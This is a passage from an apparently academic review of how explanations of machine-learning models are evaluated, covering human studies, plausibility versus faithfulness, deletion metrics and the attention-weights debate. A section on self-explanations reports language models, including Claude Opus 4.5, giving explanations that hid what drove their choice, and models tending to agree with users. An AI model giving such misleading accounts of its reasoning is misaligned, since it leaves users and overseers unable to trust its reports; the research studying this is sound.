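Suppose the computer assigns (3, 1) to bedside decisions, (1, 3) to research on genetic data, (3, 0) to a short list of rules and (1, 3) to a detailed chart. The predicted score of the rules is 3×3 + 1×0 = 9 at the bedside but only 1×3 + 3×0 = 3 in the research. The chart gets 6 and 10. The same calculation would predict the results of combinations that nobody has tried. Researchers would still have to work out what the numbers mean. They might guess that the first reflects speed and the second reflects detail, and would then have to test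 the guess.

Doshi-Velez and Kim offer some guesses in advance. Preventing medical errors at the bedside and spotting inappropriate posts on social media may need similar explanations, because both involve a fairly quick decision about one case. They suggest that tasks differ in four main ways:

- whether the user wants to know about general patterns or one decision
- which part of the problem is incomplete, and how badly
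- how much time the user has
- what the user already knows

An expert may prefer a larger model that confirms familiar facts to a smaller but more opaque one. The guesses about methods concern "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation, which could be raw features, broader concepts or whole examples. It may matter how many chunks there are, whether some are built from others, how they combine, and how the explanation presents uncertainty.

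Filling in the matrix would be expensive, because each cell needs an experiment in a real application. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted shared collections of problems that experts would be employed to work on, such as loan cases that lawyers would check for discrimination. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) proposes identifying the relevant factors first and using them to guide the design of the algorithm. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, supports the search for common factors but warns that the results will be biased unless the selection of tasks, methods and measures is balanced. That balance will be hard to achieve if researchers mostly publish, and then copy, the methods that score best.

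Testing the guesses one at a time on simplified tasks costs less. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), including Doshi-Velez and Kim, did this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote sets of rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in circumstances would affect it.

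New concepts slowed people down most. Each added about six seconds to the time taken to reach a correct answer, while each extra line of rules added about one second. Repeating the same terms in several rules had no significant effect on time, although other researchers had used repetition as a measure of interpretability and tried to minimise it. People were also faster when a concept was spelled out inside a rule than when it had its own name and definition, so shortening rules by naming concepts might make them slower to use.

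The condition on proxies calls for this kind of experiment, and the results gave one existing proxy little support. But Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and excluded more than half of them, mostly for failing practice questions, so the results describe people who could already use the rules. None of the variations had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues found similar trends for food and medicine, which they take as a sign that general design principles may exist. That seems a bit optimistic, since the two versions were essentially the same puzzles with different words. They accept that someone still has to connect these results to real tasks.

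### Problems with the scheme

The three levels rank evidence more than they define interpretability. They specify whom to test and how realistic the task should be, but not what to measure. Two teams could run application-grounded studies of the same explanation with the same doctors and reach opposite conclusions because one measured speed and the other measured errors. If the doctors did better with the explanation, they may have understood the model, or reading the explanation may have made them slow down and think.

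Timo Speith made a related point at a 2025 seminar, which Stumpf, Teso and Daly describe in *Explainability in Focus*. Speith reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable systems. Classifications of these properties often centred on the type of evaluation, such as human or mathematical. Speith wanted more attention to what people are supposed to understand, which could be the explanation, the output or the model.

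Doshi-Velez and Kim could reply that they never meant the dictionary definition to be sufficient, and that they intended the matrix to reveal what matters for each task. This is a reasonable research plan, but it leaves evaluators without a standard in the meantime. They also lack a threshold for acceptable quality. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) reviewed fifteen surveys, including Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper, and identified eleven measurable criteria but no such threshold. An experiment can show that one explanation is better than another even when both are bad. Comparing machine explanations with ones written by people would help, since it would at least show what a competent human can achieve.

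A more serious problem is that an account can be understandable and false. Suppose someone says that the film-review classifier weighs words of praise against words of criticism. Anyone can understand this, and it gives the right output for "A superb film, now streaming", but it is false because the word with the largest weight is "streaming". The definition doesn't rule out such an account. Even if a false account can't explain anything, the definition also allows for merely presenting something in understandable terms. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from incompleteness, because an account that omits the rule about "streaming" can't help anyone notice that the classifier has learned something silly.

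Some of the proposed experiments would expose the false account. Someone who believed it would expect "A dull film, now streaming" to produce a negative output, but the sum is 1 and the output is positive. A false account that predicted every output correctly would go undetected. Later authors made accuracy a separate requirement. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) includes "descriptive accuracy", the degree to which an interpretation method objectively captures what the model has learned. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), an overview by Gilpin and colleagues, distinguishes an explanation's interpretability from its completeness and notes that achieving both at once is difficult.

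Herman doubts that human judgement should have so much authority. People trust and understand models better when the models match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, a method may score better by matching them than by describing the model accurately. Herman therefore suggests two steps. Researchers might first produce a decision tree 40 levels deep that imitates the model as closely as possible, and check it by computer. They could then cut it down to 10 levels and test it on people. The seminar participants similarly wanted researchers to check that an explanation is technically sound before running a user study. Nauta and colleagues collect other complaints about user studies, including that the results are rarely replicable and that online platforms pay participants poorly.

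Herman's objection applies most strongly to forced-choice experiments. In an application-grounded study, by contrast, an appealing but false explanation should sometimes lead experts to make mistakes, which the experimenters can count.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Researchers still use Doshi-Velez and Kim's vocabulary. *XALIGN* (2026), for instance, describes its study with domain experts as closest to the application-grounded category. But testing explanations on people remains unusual, and estimates of how often it happens vary widely.

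Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers, of which 22% tested their new explanation method on people. Of those, 23% used domain experts, or about 5% of the total. The share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20% from 2016 to 2020, with no obvious change after Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) identified 97 papers with human evaluations from a five-year period and called such evaluations "rather sparse".

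Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 had phrases like "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in their titles or abstracts. They read these 253 and found that 128 had tested an explanation method on people, or 0.7% of the original total.

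This share is almost certainly too low. The search terms cover user experiments, tests, trials and interviews but omit "user study", probably the most common name for this kind of research. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. The total of 18,254 also includes papers that use explanations for scientific discovery, where Suh and colleagues accept that broader testing is probably unnecessary. Still, they point out that the share would be only 7% even if they had missed nine in ten of the relevant papers. If all 607 papers belonged to their collection, it would be about 3%.

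The best figure for recent work at the main machine-learning conferences comes from *Position*, a 2026 paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues on the field's foundations. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024. It found user studies in 11% and claims to have tested faithfulness in 56%. They checked a sample of 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%. The 11% is lower than Nauta and colleagues' 22%, but the two reviews covered different conferences and selected papers differently, so the difference doesn't show a decline.

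Many of the existing studies are weak. Of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues counted, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Many evaluations only asked whether people found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. Pičulin and colleagues found that most studies were far removed from real users and settings, and that most lacked a comparison with a baseline or a placebo explanation.

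Effort is one reason for all this. Researchers who had studied explanations in real use told AIhub, in *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023), that the work was important but hard and time-consuming. Some authors also think they don't need to test. Suh and colleagues found papers that skipped human experiments because the model was supposedly explainable by design, or because a short explanation in ordinary language seemed obviously clear. These authors treat simplicity or brevity as a proxy without validating it.

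In *Position*, Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers treat the levels separately and optimise proxy measures without checking whether they relate to real use. This is mainly a criticism of how people have applied the scheme, since Doshi-Velez and Kim said that the levels must inform each other. Doshi-Velez and Kim do, however, allow researchers to rely on a class of models that earlier experiments have validated, whereas Moshkovitz and colleagues want evidence that a proxy works for the specific task at hand. Even if short decision trees help doctors at the bedside, someone would still have to check that they help lawyers look for discrimination in loans.

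## Faithful explanations and convincing explanations

An explanation of a model can be easy to understand and still be false. In 2020, the natural language processing researchers Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg tried to address this by separating two properties that many papers conflate. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Other authors call plausibility "persuasiveness" and faithfulness "fidelity" or "descriptive accuracy". Jacovi and Goldberg complain that most papers don't name the property they test.

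Herman draws a similar distinction between descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, and persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the reader. These terms don't mean quite the same as "faithful" and "convincing". For example, cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 makes it persuasive in Herman's sense, but a doctor may still find the shorter tree unconvincing.

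### Each property without the other

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that is trained on explanations people wrote and puts a model's reasons into words, as in the game-playing system that Lipton cites. Training rewards the generator for sentences like the human ones, whether or not they match what the model did. If the model called a review positive because of the word "streaming", the generator will probably still mention praise for the film.

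People can like such explanations very much. *Rationalization* (2017) tested three agents that performed the same task identically and differed only in their explanations. One announced each action ("I will move right"), one reported numbers, and one gave reasons in everyday language generated by a neural network. People rated the explanations with reasons highest. Since the agents behaved identically, the ratings measure people's response to the wording, not how any agent chose its actions.

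The other example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation describes how the model reached it. If the explanation cites earlier offences when the model relied mostly on the defendant's postcode, the judge has no reason to object, and the defendant's lawyer will contest the role of the offences instead of the postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since an absurd one would have made the judge suspicious.

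Explanation B, which marks "streaming" in the film-review example, is less plausible than explanation A, because nearly everyone asked which word makes the review positive will choose "superb", as A does. If a highlight means "this word counted most", B is faithful and A isn't, but if it only means "this word counted", both are faithful and incomplete. Anyone who tests a highlight for faithfulness has to decide which of these it means, whereas people will readily rate its plausibility without knowing.

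### The five guidelines

Jacovi and Goldberg offer five rules for researchers who want to evaluate faithfulness:

1. Say whether you are evaluating faithfulness or plausibility, and use a method that suits it.
2. Don't ask people to judge the quality of the explanation.
3. Don't score the explanation against correct answers that people have provided.
4. Don't trust a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" until someone has tested it.
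5. Don't infer faithfulness from how well people perform a task with the explanation, since they may do better merely because explanations happen to look more sensible when the model is right.

The rule about correct answers matters most when the model is wrong. The film-review classifier wrongly calls "A dull film, now streaming" positive. An annotator would label the review negative and mark "dull" as the reason. A faithful explanation of the classifier's output has to mark "streaming", since "dull" counted against that output. Scoring explanations against the annotator's choice would reward one that marked "dull" instead.

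### Can people judge faithfulness?

The ban on human judgement rests on a short argument. Jacovi and Goldberg give it in a couple of sentences, and spelling it out takes four steps:

1. To judge whether an explanation is faithful, a person has to know how the model reasoned.
2. A person who knew that would not need the explanation.
3. The people who rate explanations do need them.
4. So these people can't judge faithfulness, and their ratings measure plausibility.

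It seems that people need to know how a model reasoned to confirm an explanation, but not to catch a false one. Someone who knows only the classifier's output for "A dull film, now streaming" can refute the claim that it weighs praise against criticism. Jacovi and Goldberg could accept this example, because the person is checking a prediction and not giving an opinion of the explanation. They list forward simulation among the existing ways to test faithfulness. Their rule therefore excludes people's opinions of explanations, but not experiments in which people take part.

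Someone who already knows how a model works doesn't need an explanation of it, but she may be judging the explanation on somebody else's behalf. *How do I fool you?* (2019) studied trust in a model for bail decisions among 47 law students. The "black box" was really an interpretable model, so the study could test whether people who saw how it worked would trust it. An explanation counted as misleading if it led people to a different verdict than seeing the model itself did. An auditor with access to a company's model could run a similar test on the explanations the company sends to customers.

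Most experts have only partial knowledge of a model. An engineer may know which inputs it receives but not how it uses them. If race isn't among the inputs, she can reject any explanation that says the model used the defendant's race as an input, as a stand-in model that includes race might suggest. If age is among them, she still can't tell whether an explanation that cites age is right. Partial knowledge is generally more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them.

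Many data scientists misunderstand the explanation tools they use, according to *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020). The researchers watched 11 data scientists use such tools on income data with deliberately planted faults, then surveyed 197 more. For one fault, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and many leaned towards deploying the model even after seeing something suspicious. Participants leaned this way even when the explanations had been manipulated to make no sense, though experienced people did so less often. These results suggest that experience improves judgement, but not enough for an expert's approval to serve as a test of faithfulness.

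The last step, from "they can't judge faithfulness" to "their ratings measure plausibility", doesn't always hold. If a model reasons much as people do, the explanations that people find convincing will often be the faithful ones, so ratings will be some evidence of faithfulness. But we need other evidence that the model reasons like a person, and this is usually what the explanation was supposed to help us find out. I think the argument therefore shows that ratings alone are not enough, although it overstates how little people can know.

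### What ratings and human-marked words measure

By this argument, if people choose explanation A in Doshi-Velez and Kim's forced-choice task, we learn only that "superb" is the reason they themselves would have given. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) reports a similar result. Human judges rated the explanations of a text classifier trained on words that people had marked as reasons above those of a classifier trained without the marks. The ratings would look the same whether the training made the classifier rely on more sensible words, which would be a real improvement in the model, or changed only the words it displays.

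Researchers can also measure plausibility without asking people to rate explanations. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, define it as the similarity between the machine's explanation and a human one in the same format. In Nauta and colleagues' review, 62 of the 181 papers with at least one quantitative evaluation measured plausibility, more than measured any of the other eleven criteria.

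*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language tasks with human-marked words, includes two measures of how closely a machine's highlights match a person's. Intersection over union divides the number of words that both marked by the number that either marked. The token F1 score combines precision, the share of machine-marked words that the person also marked, with recall, the share of human-marked words that the machine also marked. It is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum.

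Suppose an annotator marks "superb film". Explanation A, "superb", has an intersection over union of 1/2. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2, so its F1 score is 0.67. Explanation B scores zero on both measures. A highlight of "superb film" would score 1 on both, although "film" has no effect on the classifier.

Real systems show similar gaps. *Why do you think that?* (2020) reports results for a system that selects some words from a film review and then classifies the review from those words alone. It scored 92.0 out of 100 at classifying reviews but only 1.2 on the overlap between its selections and human-marked passages. Training a version on the human marks raised the overlap score to 12.4 but lowered token F1, which measures word-by-word agreement, from 32.2 to 28.5. The highlights therefore became more plausible by one measure and less plausible by the other. The human marks can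 also be incomplete. In *ERASER*, annotators generally marked only enough words to justify a label, so a model can lose points for using good evidence that an annotator left out.

Plausibility also depends on who is judging the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that technical language may convince a layperson of a diagnosis when a doctor would spot a mistake in it, and that annotators with different backgrounds give different reasons for calling the same post hateful. Scoring a machine's explanation against one person's explanation treats other reasonable explanations as errors. Collecting explanations from several people would give a better measure of plausibility, but it would not help us learn what the model did.

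### Testing models that are interpretable by design

Under the fourth guideline, explanations from models like those Rudin recommends must pass the same tests as post-hoc ones. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is attention, a part of many language networks that calculates how much weight to give each word. Researchers displayed these weights as a ready-made heat-map and often took them to be faithful because the network does use them. But by the time a network applies the weights, it has usually mixed information from neighbouring words into each position, so a high weight on "film" may reflect information from "superb". Later researchers cast doubt on attention as an explanation, in one case by training models that imitated an original model's predictions with different attention weights.

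The warning applies less to the simplest of Rudin's models. The film-review classifier's whole calculation is the three weights and the formula, which a person can check in a minute. The warning matters more when people can read only one part of a model and the rest is an ordinary neural network.

### The case for dropping plausibility

Jin, Li and Hamarneh go further than the guidelines and want researchers to stop using plausibility to choose or improve explanation methods. They think an explanation should expose a model's errors and biases, much as peer review exposes flaws in a paper. Selecting for plausibility encourages methods that hide these problems.

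They give the example of a model that is right 90% of the time. A hospital picks the most plausible of several explanation methods, and doctors then accept the model's predictions in an extra 5% of cases. If explanations look equally good for right and wrong predictions, a tenth of those extra acceptances will be mistakes, or 0.5% of all cases.

They also prove that plausibility of this kind can't make a doctor and a model better together than the better of the two alone. Let m be the model's accuracy, h the doctor's, and f the share of predictions that she accepts. If she accepts right and wrong predictions equally often, and uses her own judgement for the rest, a simple version of their accuracy together is

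fm + (1 − f)h

With m = 0.9, h = 0.8 and f = 0.5, this comes to 0.85. It is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it can't exceed the larger one. To beat the model, the doctor has to accept its correct predictions more often than its wrong ones. By their formula, if she accepts half of the wrong predictions, she must accept more than 78% of the correct ones.

The proof assumes that explanations are equally plausible whether the prediction is right or wrong. That seems fair for a text generator that always sounds reasonable, but less fair for a faithful heat-map. If the model missed the tumour because it relied on the edge of the scan, a faithful heat-map will highlight the edge, and the doctor will notice. Plausibility is informative here because the method is faithful. Jin, Li and Hamarneh allow for something like this when they say researchers may use plausibility as a means to another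 end, such as helping users detect errors.

A simpler argument for plausibility is that people won't accept or understand explanations that clash with what they know. Dembinsky and colleagues include plausibility among the properties to aim for partly for this reason. Jin, Li and Hamarneh respond with the example of a program that tells bees from flies in photographs. Its heat-map highlights parts of the insect that a person wouldn't have chosen, and it is baffling on its own. Adding a few words about what those parts show makes it understandable, even though they still aren't the parts a person would choose.

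### When agreement with experts is the right aim

Users sometimes need an explanation in their own terms. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, note that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels were active. This need is partly about vocabulary. A method can use a doctor's concepts and still accurately show that the model relied on the wrong ones.

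A heat-map that matches the location of a lesion is useful in itself, because a doctor may examine or operate on the place it shows. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, assesses plausibility separately from fidelity and usefulness. It compares two heat-map methods on artificial mammograms, where the exact location of each lesion is known. Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the network to see what changes, matched the lesions much better than Eigen CAM, which summarises the network's main patterns of activity. The known locations can be used to check whether a heat-map marks the lesion, but not whether it marks what the network used to find the lesion.

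An explanation used for teaching may not need to be faithful. A student who asks a tutoring program why an answer is correct wants a correct reason that she can follow, and may not care how the program found the answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a later paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, lists teaching among the purposes of human explanation, although it treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue. Even in teaching, agreement with what people already believe can be the wrong goal. Orgad and colleagues cite researchers who extracted chess concepts from a model. The concepts were valuable because they were new to human players, and the researchers found that players could learn them.

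*The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) measures whether explanation methods group input features in ways that experts would recognise. For example, an image model receives pixels, but surgeons talk about organs such as the liver and the gallbladder, so a method that groups pixels should produce groups that match organs. The benchmark covers six datasets from medicine, psychology and cosmology, and experts in each field helped to define what counts as a good group.

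For the surgical images, the score of a group is its intersection over union with the organ it matches best. Each pixel gets the average score of the groups that contain it, or zero if there are none, and the FIXScore is the average over all pixels. Because of this averaging, proposing a perfect set of groups twice doesn't raise the score. For example, an image might have four pixels, with one organ covering pixels 1 and 2 and another covering 3 and 4. If a method proposes one group, containing pixels 1, 2 and 3, its best match is the first organ. The group and the organ share two pixels and together cover three, so the group scores 2/3. Pixels 1, 2 and 3 each get 2/3 and pixel 4 gets zero, so the FIXScore is 0.5.

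Existing methods did badly. On the gallbladder surgery images, the best segmentation method scored 0.36, while treating the entire image as a single group scored 0.46. The formula gives a single group a score equal to the share of the image that the largest marked structure fills, so a useless answer can score well when that structure is big. On maps of matter in the universe, the best method scored 0.559 and random groups scored 0.551. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues conclude that the field needs better methods, but these baselines suggest that some of the scores need work too. The formula also ignores the model's prediction, so a perfect FIXScore would show that a method groups features suitably, but not that its explanations are faithful to the model.

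Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), in *T-FIX*, extend the idea to explanations in words. Experts agree on a list of criteria for each task, such as that being over 65 makes sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, progress faster. A language model then scores each explanation in four stages:

1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions.
2. It discards claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the prediction.
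3. It groups the remaining claims under the experts' criteria and scores each group 1, 0.5 or 0 for complete, partial or no agreement.
4. It gives each claim the best score among its groups and averages over all the claims, counting discarded ones as zero.

Suppose an explanation of a high sepsis risk mentions a temperature of 102°F, a fast heartbeat, the patient's age of 37 and visible distress that nobody recorded. If the temperature and heartbeat each fully match a criterion and the age matches none, the four claims score 1, 1, 0 and 0, in that order, and the explanation gets 0.5.

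Havaldar and colleagues tested six models that were current in January 2026, with four styles of prompt. Average scores for recognising emotions in online comments were all above 0.65, but none for sepsis exceeded 0.57. More elaborate prompts didn't reliably help. A model's accuracy was not consistently related to how well its explanations matched the experts' criteria, so a correct answer doesn't indicate that the model gave an expert's reasons. The criteria came from an AI literature search, and a few experts per field reviewed them and left about 90% unchanged. A larger panel writing its own criteria might have produced a different list.

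I would treat a high T-FIX score as a sign that an explanation gives a clinician something relevant to check, but not as a sign that the model used those reasons. A model trained on enough medical textbooks can cite temperature and heart rate regardless of what produced its prediction, and an explanation that accurately reported the model's reliance on something odd would score lower.

### Convincing self-explanations

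*From Plausible to Actionable* calls language models' self-explanations highly plausible but gives several reasons to doubt that they are faithful. A model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without a record of how it reached the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Models also tend to agree with users, which makes their explanations more welcome but no more accurate.

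Arguments written by language models can change people's minds even on matters of common sense. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible various answers to everyday questions were. Model-written arguments for or against an answer shifted the ratings, sometimes towards implausible answers. People in the study rated answers, not explanations, but if an explanation can also make a wrong answer look right, people's satisfaction with it is a poor reason to trust the model.

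Convincing people also differs from informing them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With so few participants, the gain in accuracy may be noise, and even if it is real, it is far too small to justify the rise in confidence.

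Models' reports about their own state have a similar problem. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tested statements such as "I'm uncertain" by changing the wording around a task while keeping the model's functional state fixed. The reports shifted with the wording.

There is also evidence that self-explanations can carry real information on average, although any particular one may leave out what a reader most needs to know. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, other models tried to predict a model's answers with and without its self-explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The paper also includes a badly misleading explanation. A model explained its choice in a dilemma about whether a car should swerve, then acted against that explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. The explanation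 gave no hint that gender mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question.

Training may make models' explanations of their own predictions more faithful. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a heat-map method to find a word that was important to a prediction, then trained models to give such words as their explanations. The benefits carried over between three styles of explanation. A text generator trained on human explanations of the review "A superb film, now streaming" would learn to say "superb", whereas a good heat-map would teach it to say "streaming". The training can only be as reliable as the heat-maps, so someone has to test those for faithfulness first.

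## How faithfulness is tested

Researchers have no known correct explanations to compare against, so they test for faithfulness by choosing a property they think a faithful explanation would have and checking for it. Jacovi and Goldberg found that these tests varied from paper to paper but rested on three assumptions, which most papers left unstated. They stated the assumptions without endorsing them and left discussion of their merits for future work. All three have counterexamples that a reader can check by hand.

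### Three assumptions behind the tests

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions, and an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different predictions from the model's own. Researchers rely on this assumption when they score a stand-in model by how often it agrees with the original, or ask people to predict the model's output from an explanation.

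Sorting is a counterexample to the model assumption. A selection sort finds the smallest number in a list, moves it to the front, and repeats this with the rest. A merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half, and combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. Given 3, 1, 4, 2, the selection sort picks out 1, then 2, then 3, while the merge sort first makes the pairs 1, 3 and 2, 4. Both return 1, 2, 3, 4, and their outputs match for every other list too. Faithful explanations of the two procedures have to differ, but under the model assumption, that difference would count against the explanation method. Someone who wrongly believed that the selection sort worked by merging would also predict its output correctly every time.

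The prediction assumption is that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Researchers have tested heat-maps this way by shifting every input value by the same amount and checking whether the heat-map changes when the output doesn't. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this is harder with text because words can't change by a tiny amount. *Towards Transparent AI* describes two consistency tests that correspond to the model and prediction assumptions. They check whether a heat-map's scores stay stable when researchers change the model's configuration or slightly change the input.

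Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with an income of at least 30,000. It makes the same comparison for an applicant with 29,999 and one with 30,001, but refuses the first and approves the second. The assumption can also fail when the decisions agree. If a decision tree uses savings for people over 40 and income for everyone else, it may approve a 40-year-old and a 41-year-old with the same finances for different reasons. An accurate explanation would mention income for the 40-year-old and savings for the 41-year-old, and would fail the test.

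The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. From this, Jacovi and Goldberg conclude only that heat-maps can be faithful under certain circumstances. The assumption fails, for example, when a classifier calls a review positive only if it contains both "not" and "bad". Deleting either word from such a review changes the output, so each seems to deserve all the credit. Splitting the credit equally is no better, because it suggests that "not" would have some effect without "bad".

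This can matter to people who have been refused a loan. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons that American lenders must give to rejected applicants. The method divides the gap between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among the possible reasons. In one of the paper's examples, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a letter with room for two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Correcting either of the first two factors would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in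 the letter. If the record of the applicant's credit use was wrong, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

Whether contributions are independent can also depend on the scale used to measure them. In the review "A superb film, now streaming", "superb" adds 1 to the film-review classifier's sum and "streaming" adds 3, so removing both lowers the sum by exactly 4. Removing "superb" alone lowers the probability by 0.029 and removing "streaming" alone lowers it by 0.251. Removing both lowers it by 0.482, which is more than the two separate drops added together (0.280). A heat-map, which gives each word one score, can therefore describe the effects of all three removals exactly for the sum but not for the probability.

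### The dispute over attention weights

In 2019, two teams reached different conclusions about whether attention weights explain a network's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that read a text in both directions, give each word a weight, and base the prediction on the weighted average of the words' representations. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

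"Attention is not Explanation" kept the rest of each trained network fixed and searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01. The search often found very different weights that met this limit. In one negative film review, the network gave a lot of weight to the word "waste". Moving that weight to other words, mainly "was", left the predicted probability that the review was positive at 0.01. There were exceptions, especially among patients whom a network identified as diabetic, probably because a few words in their records clearly indicated the diagnosis.

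Jain and Wallace also ranked words by their attention weights and by how sensitive the output was to each word. On IMDb film reviews, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.37, where 0 means no agreement and 1 perfect agreement. In a simpler network that didn't mix information between words, the correlation was about 0.65, which suggests that the disagreement was largely due to the mixing.

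Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced the alternative weights. The part of a network that computes the weights is trained together with the rest, but Jain and Wallace had replaced its output separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that attention could provide an explanation, though not necessarily the only one. On two collections of news articles, they found that making all the weights equal barely affected performance, so changing the weights there couldn't reveal much about attention.

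These overwritten weights are evidence that attention is unfaithful under the prediction assumption, but not under the model assumption. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, Jain and Wallace rely on the prediction assumption, under which attention is unfaithful because the explanation changes while the input and output stay the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the model assumption, which is about comparing whole models. Overwriting the weights for one review doesn't create another trained model, so the experiment doesn't provide the counterexample needed under this assumption.

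Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. They succeeded on several datasets, though the weights couldn't differ as much as the overwritten ones. Next, they gave each set of weights to a simple network that processes every word separately. On the IMDb reviews, this network had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an imitating network's weights. The imitating network's weights did as well as the original ones on only one of four datasets. This is good evidence that the original weights identify words useful for the task, but the original network may not have relied on those words.

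Taken literally, the model assumption still counts against attention, because the imitators make nearly the same predictions with different weights. But as the sorting example suggests, a network trained to attend to different words may work differently, so both sets of weights could be accurate. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) concludes more narrowly that if different weights can produce the same prediction, we can't explain the prediction by saying that it would have changed if the weights had been different.

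### Removing the highlighted words

A more direct way to test a highlight is to delete words and see what happens to the output. The *ERASER* benchmark has two measures of this kind, which both use the probability of the label that the model originally chose:

comprehensiveness = probability with the full text − probability without the highlighted words

sufficiency = probability with the full text − probability with only the highlighted words

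High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the model needed the highlighted words. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means that those words are nearly enough to produce the original output. The film-review classifier gives "A superb film, now streaming" a 0.982 probability of being positive, so the two explanations score as follows:

| Explanation | Probability without the word | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only the word | Sufficiency |
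|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ("superb") | 0.953 | 0.029 | 0.731 | 0.251 |
| B ("streaming") | 0.731 | 0.251 | 0.953 | 0.029 |

B is better on both measures. The same numbers appear in both rows because only two words in the review affect the classifier, so removing one has the same effect as keeping only the other.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses a simpler version that checks whether the label changes, then averages the results over highlights of different sizes. For these one-word highlights, checking the label can't distinguish A from B, because the classifier still predicts "positive" when either word is removed and when either word is left on its own.

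As with photographs, deleting part of a text can leave an input unlike anything the model has seen. This doesn't affect the film-review classifier, which ignores everything except three words, but a neural network trained on complete reviews may give strange outputs for the single word "superb". If it has learned that very short reviews are usually negative, keeping only the highlighted words will lower the probability of "positive" whichever words they are, and a faithful highlight will get a bad sufficiency score. Deleting words from the middle of a sentence can also change the output because the remaining text is garbled, which makes the deleted words look more important than they were.

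Replacing words instead of deleting them helps only if the replacements are natural and neutral, and different replacements can give different scores. A procedure called ROAR removes features and retrains the model so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar, but the retrained model may work differently from the original.

### Why the measures disagree

If a classifier only adds up word weights, comprehensiveness and sufficiency always rank two highlights in the same order. Deleting the highlight with the larger total weight lowers the classifier's score more, and keeping only that highlight preserves more of the score. The two measures can rank highlights differently when the effect of one word depends on other words.

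Another hypothetical classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive if it contains the whole phrase "great acting" or "clever plot", and 0.5 otherwise. The review is "Great acting, clever plot". One explanation highlights "great acting", and another highlights "great" and "clever".

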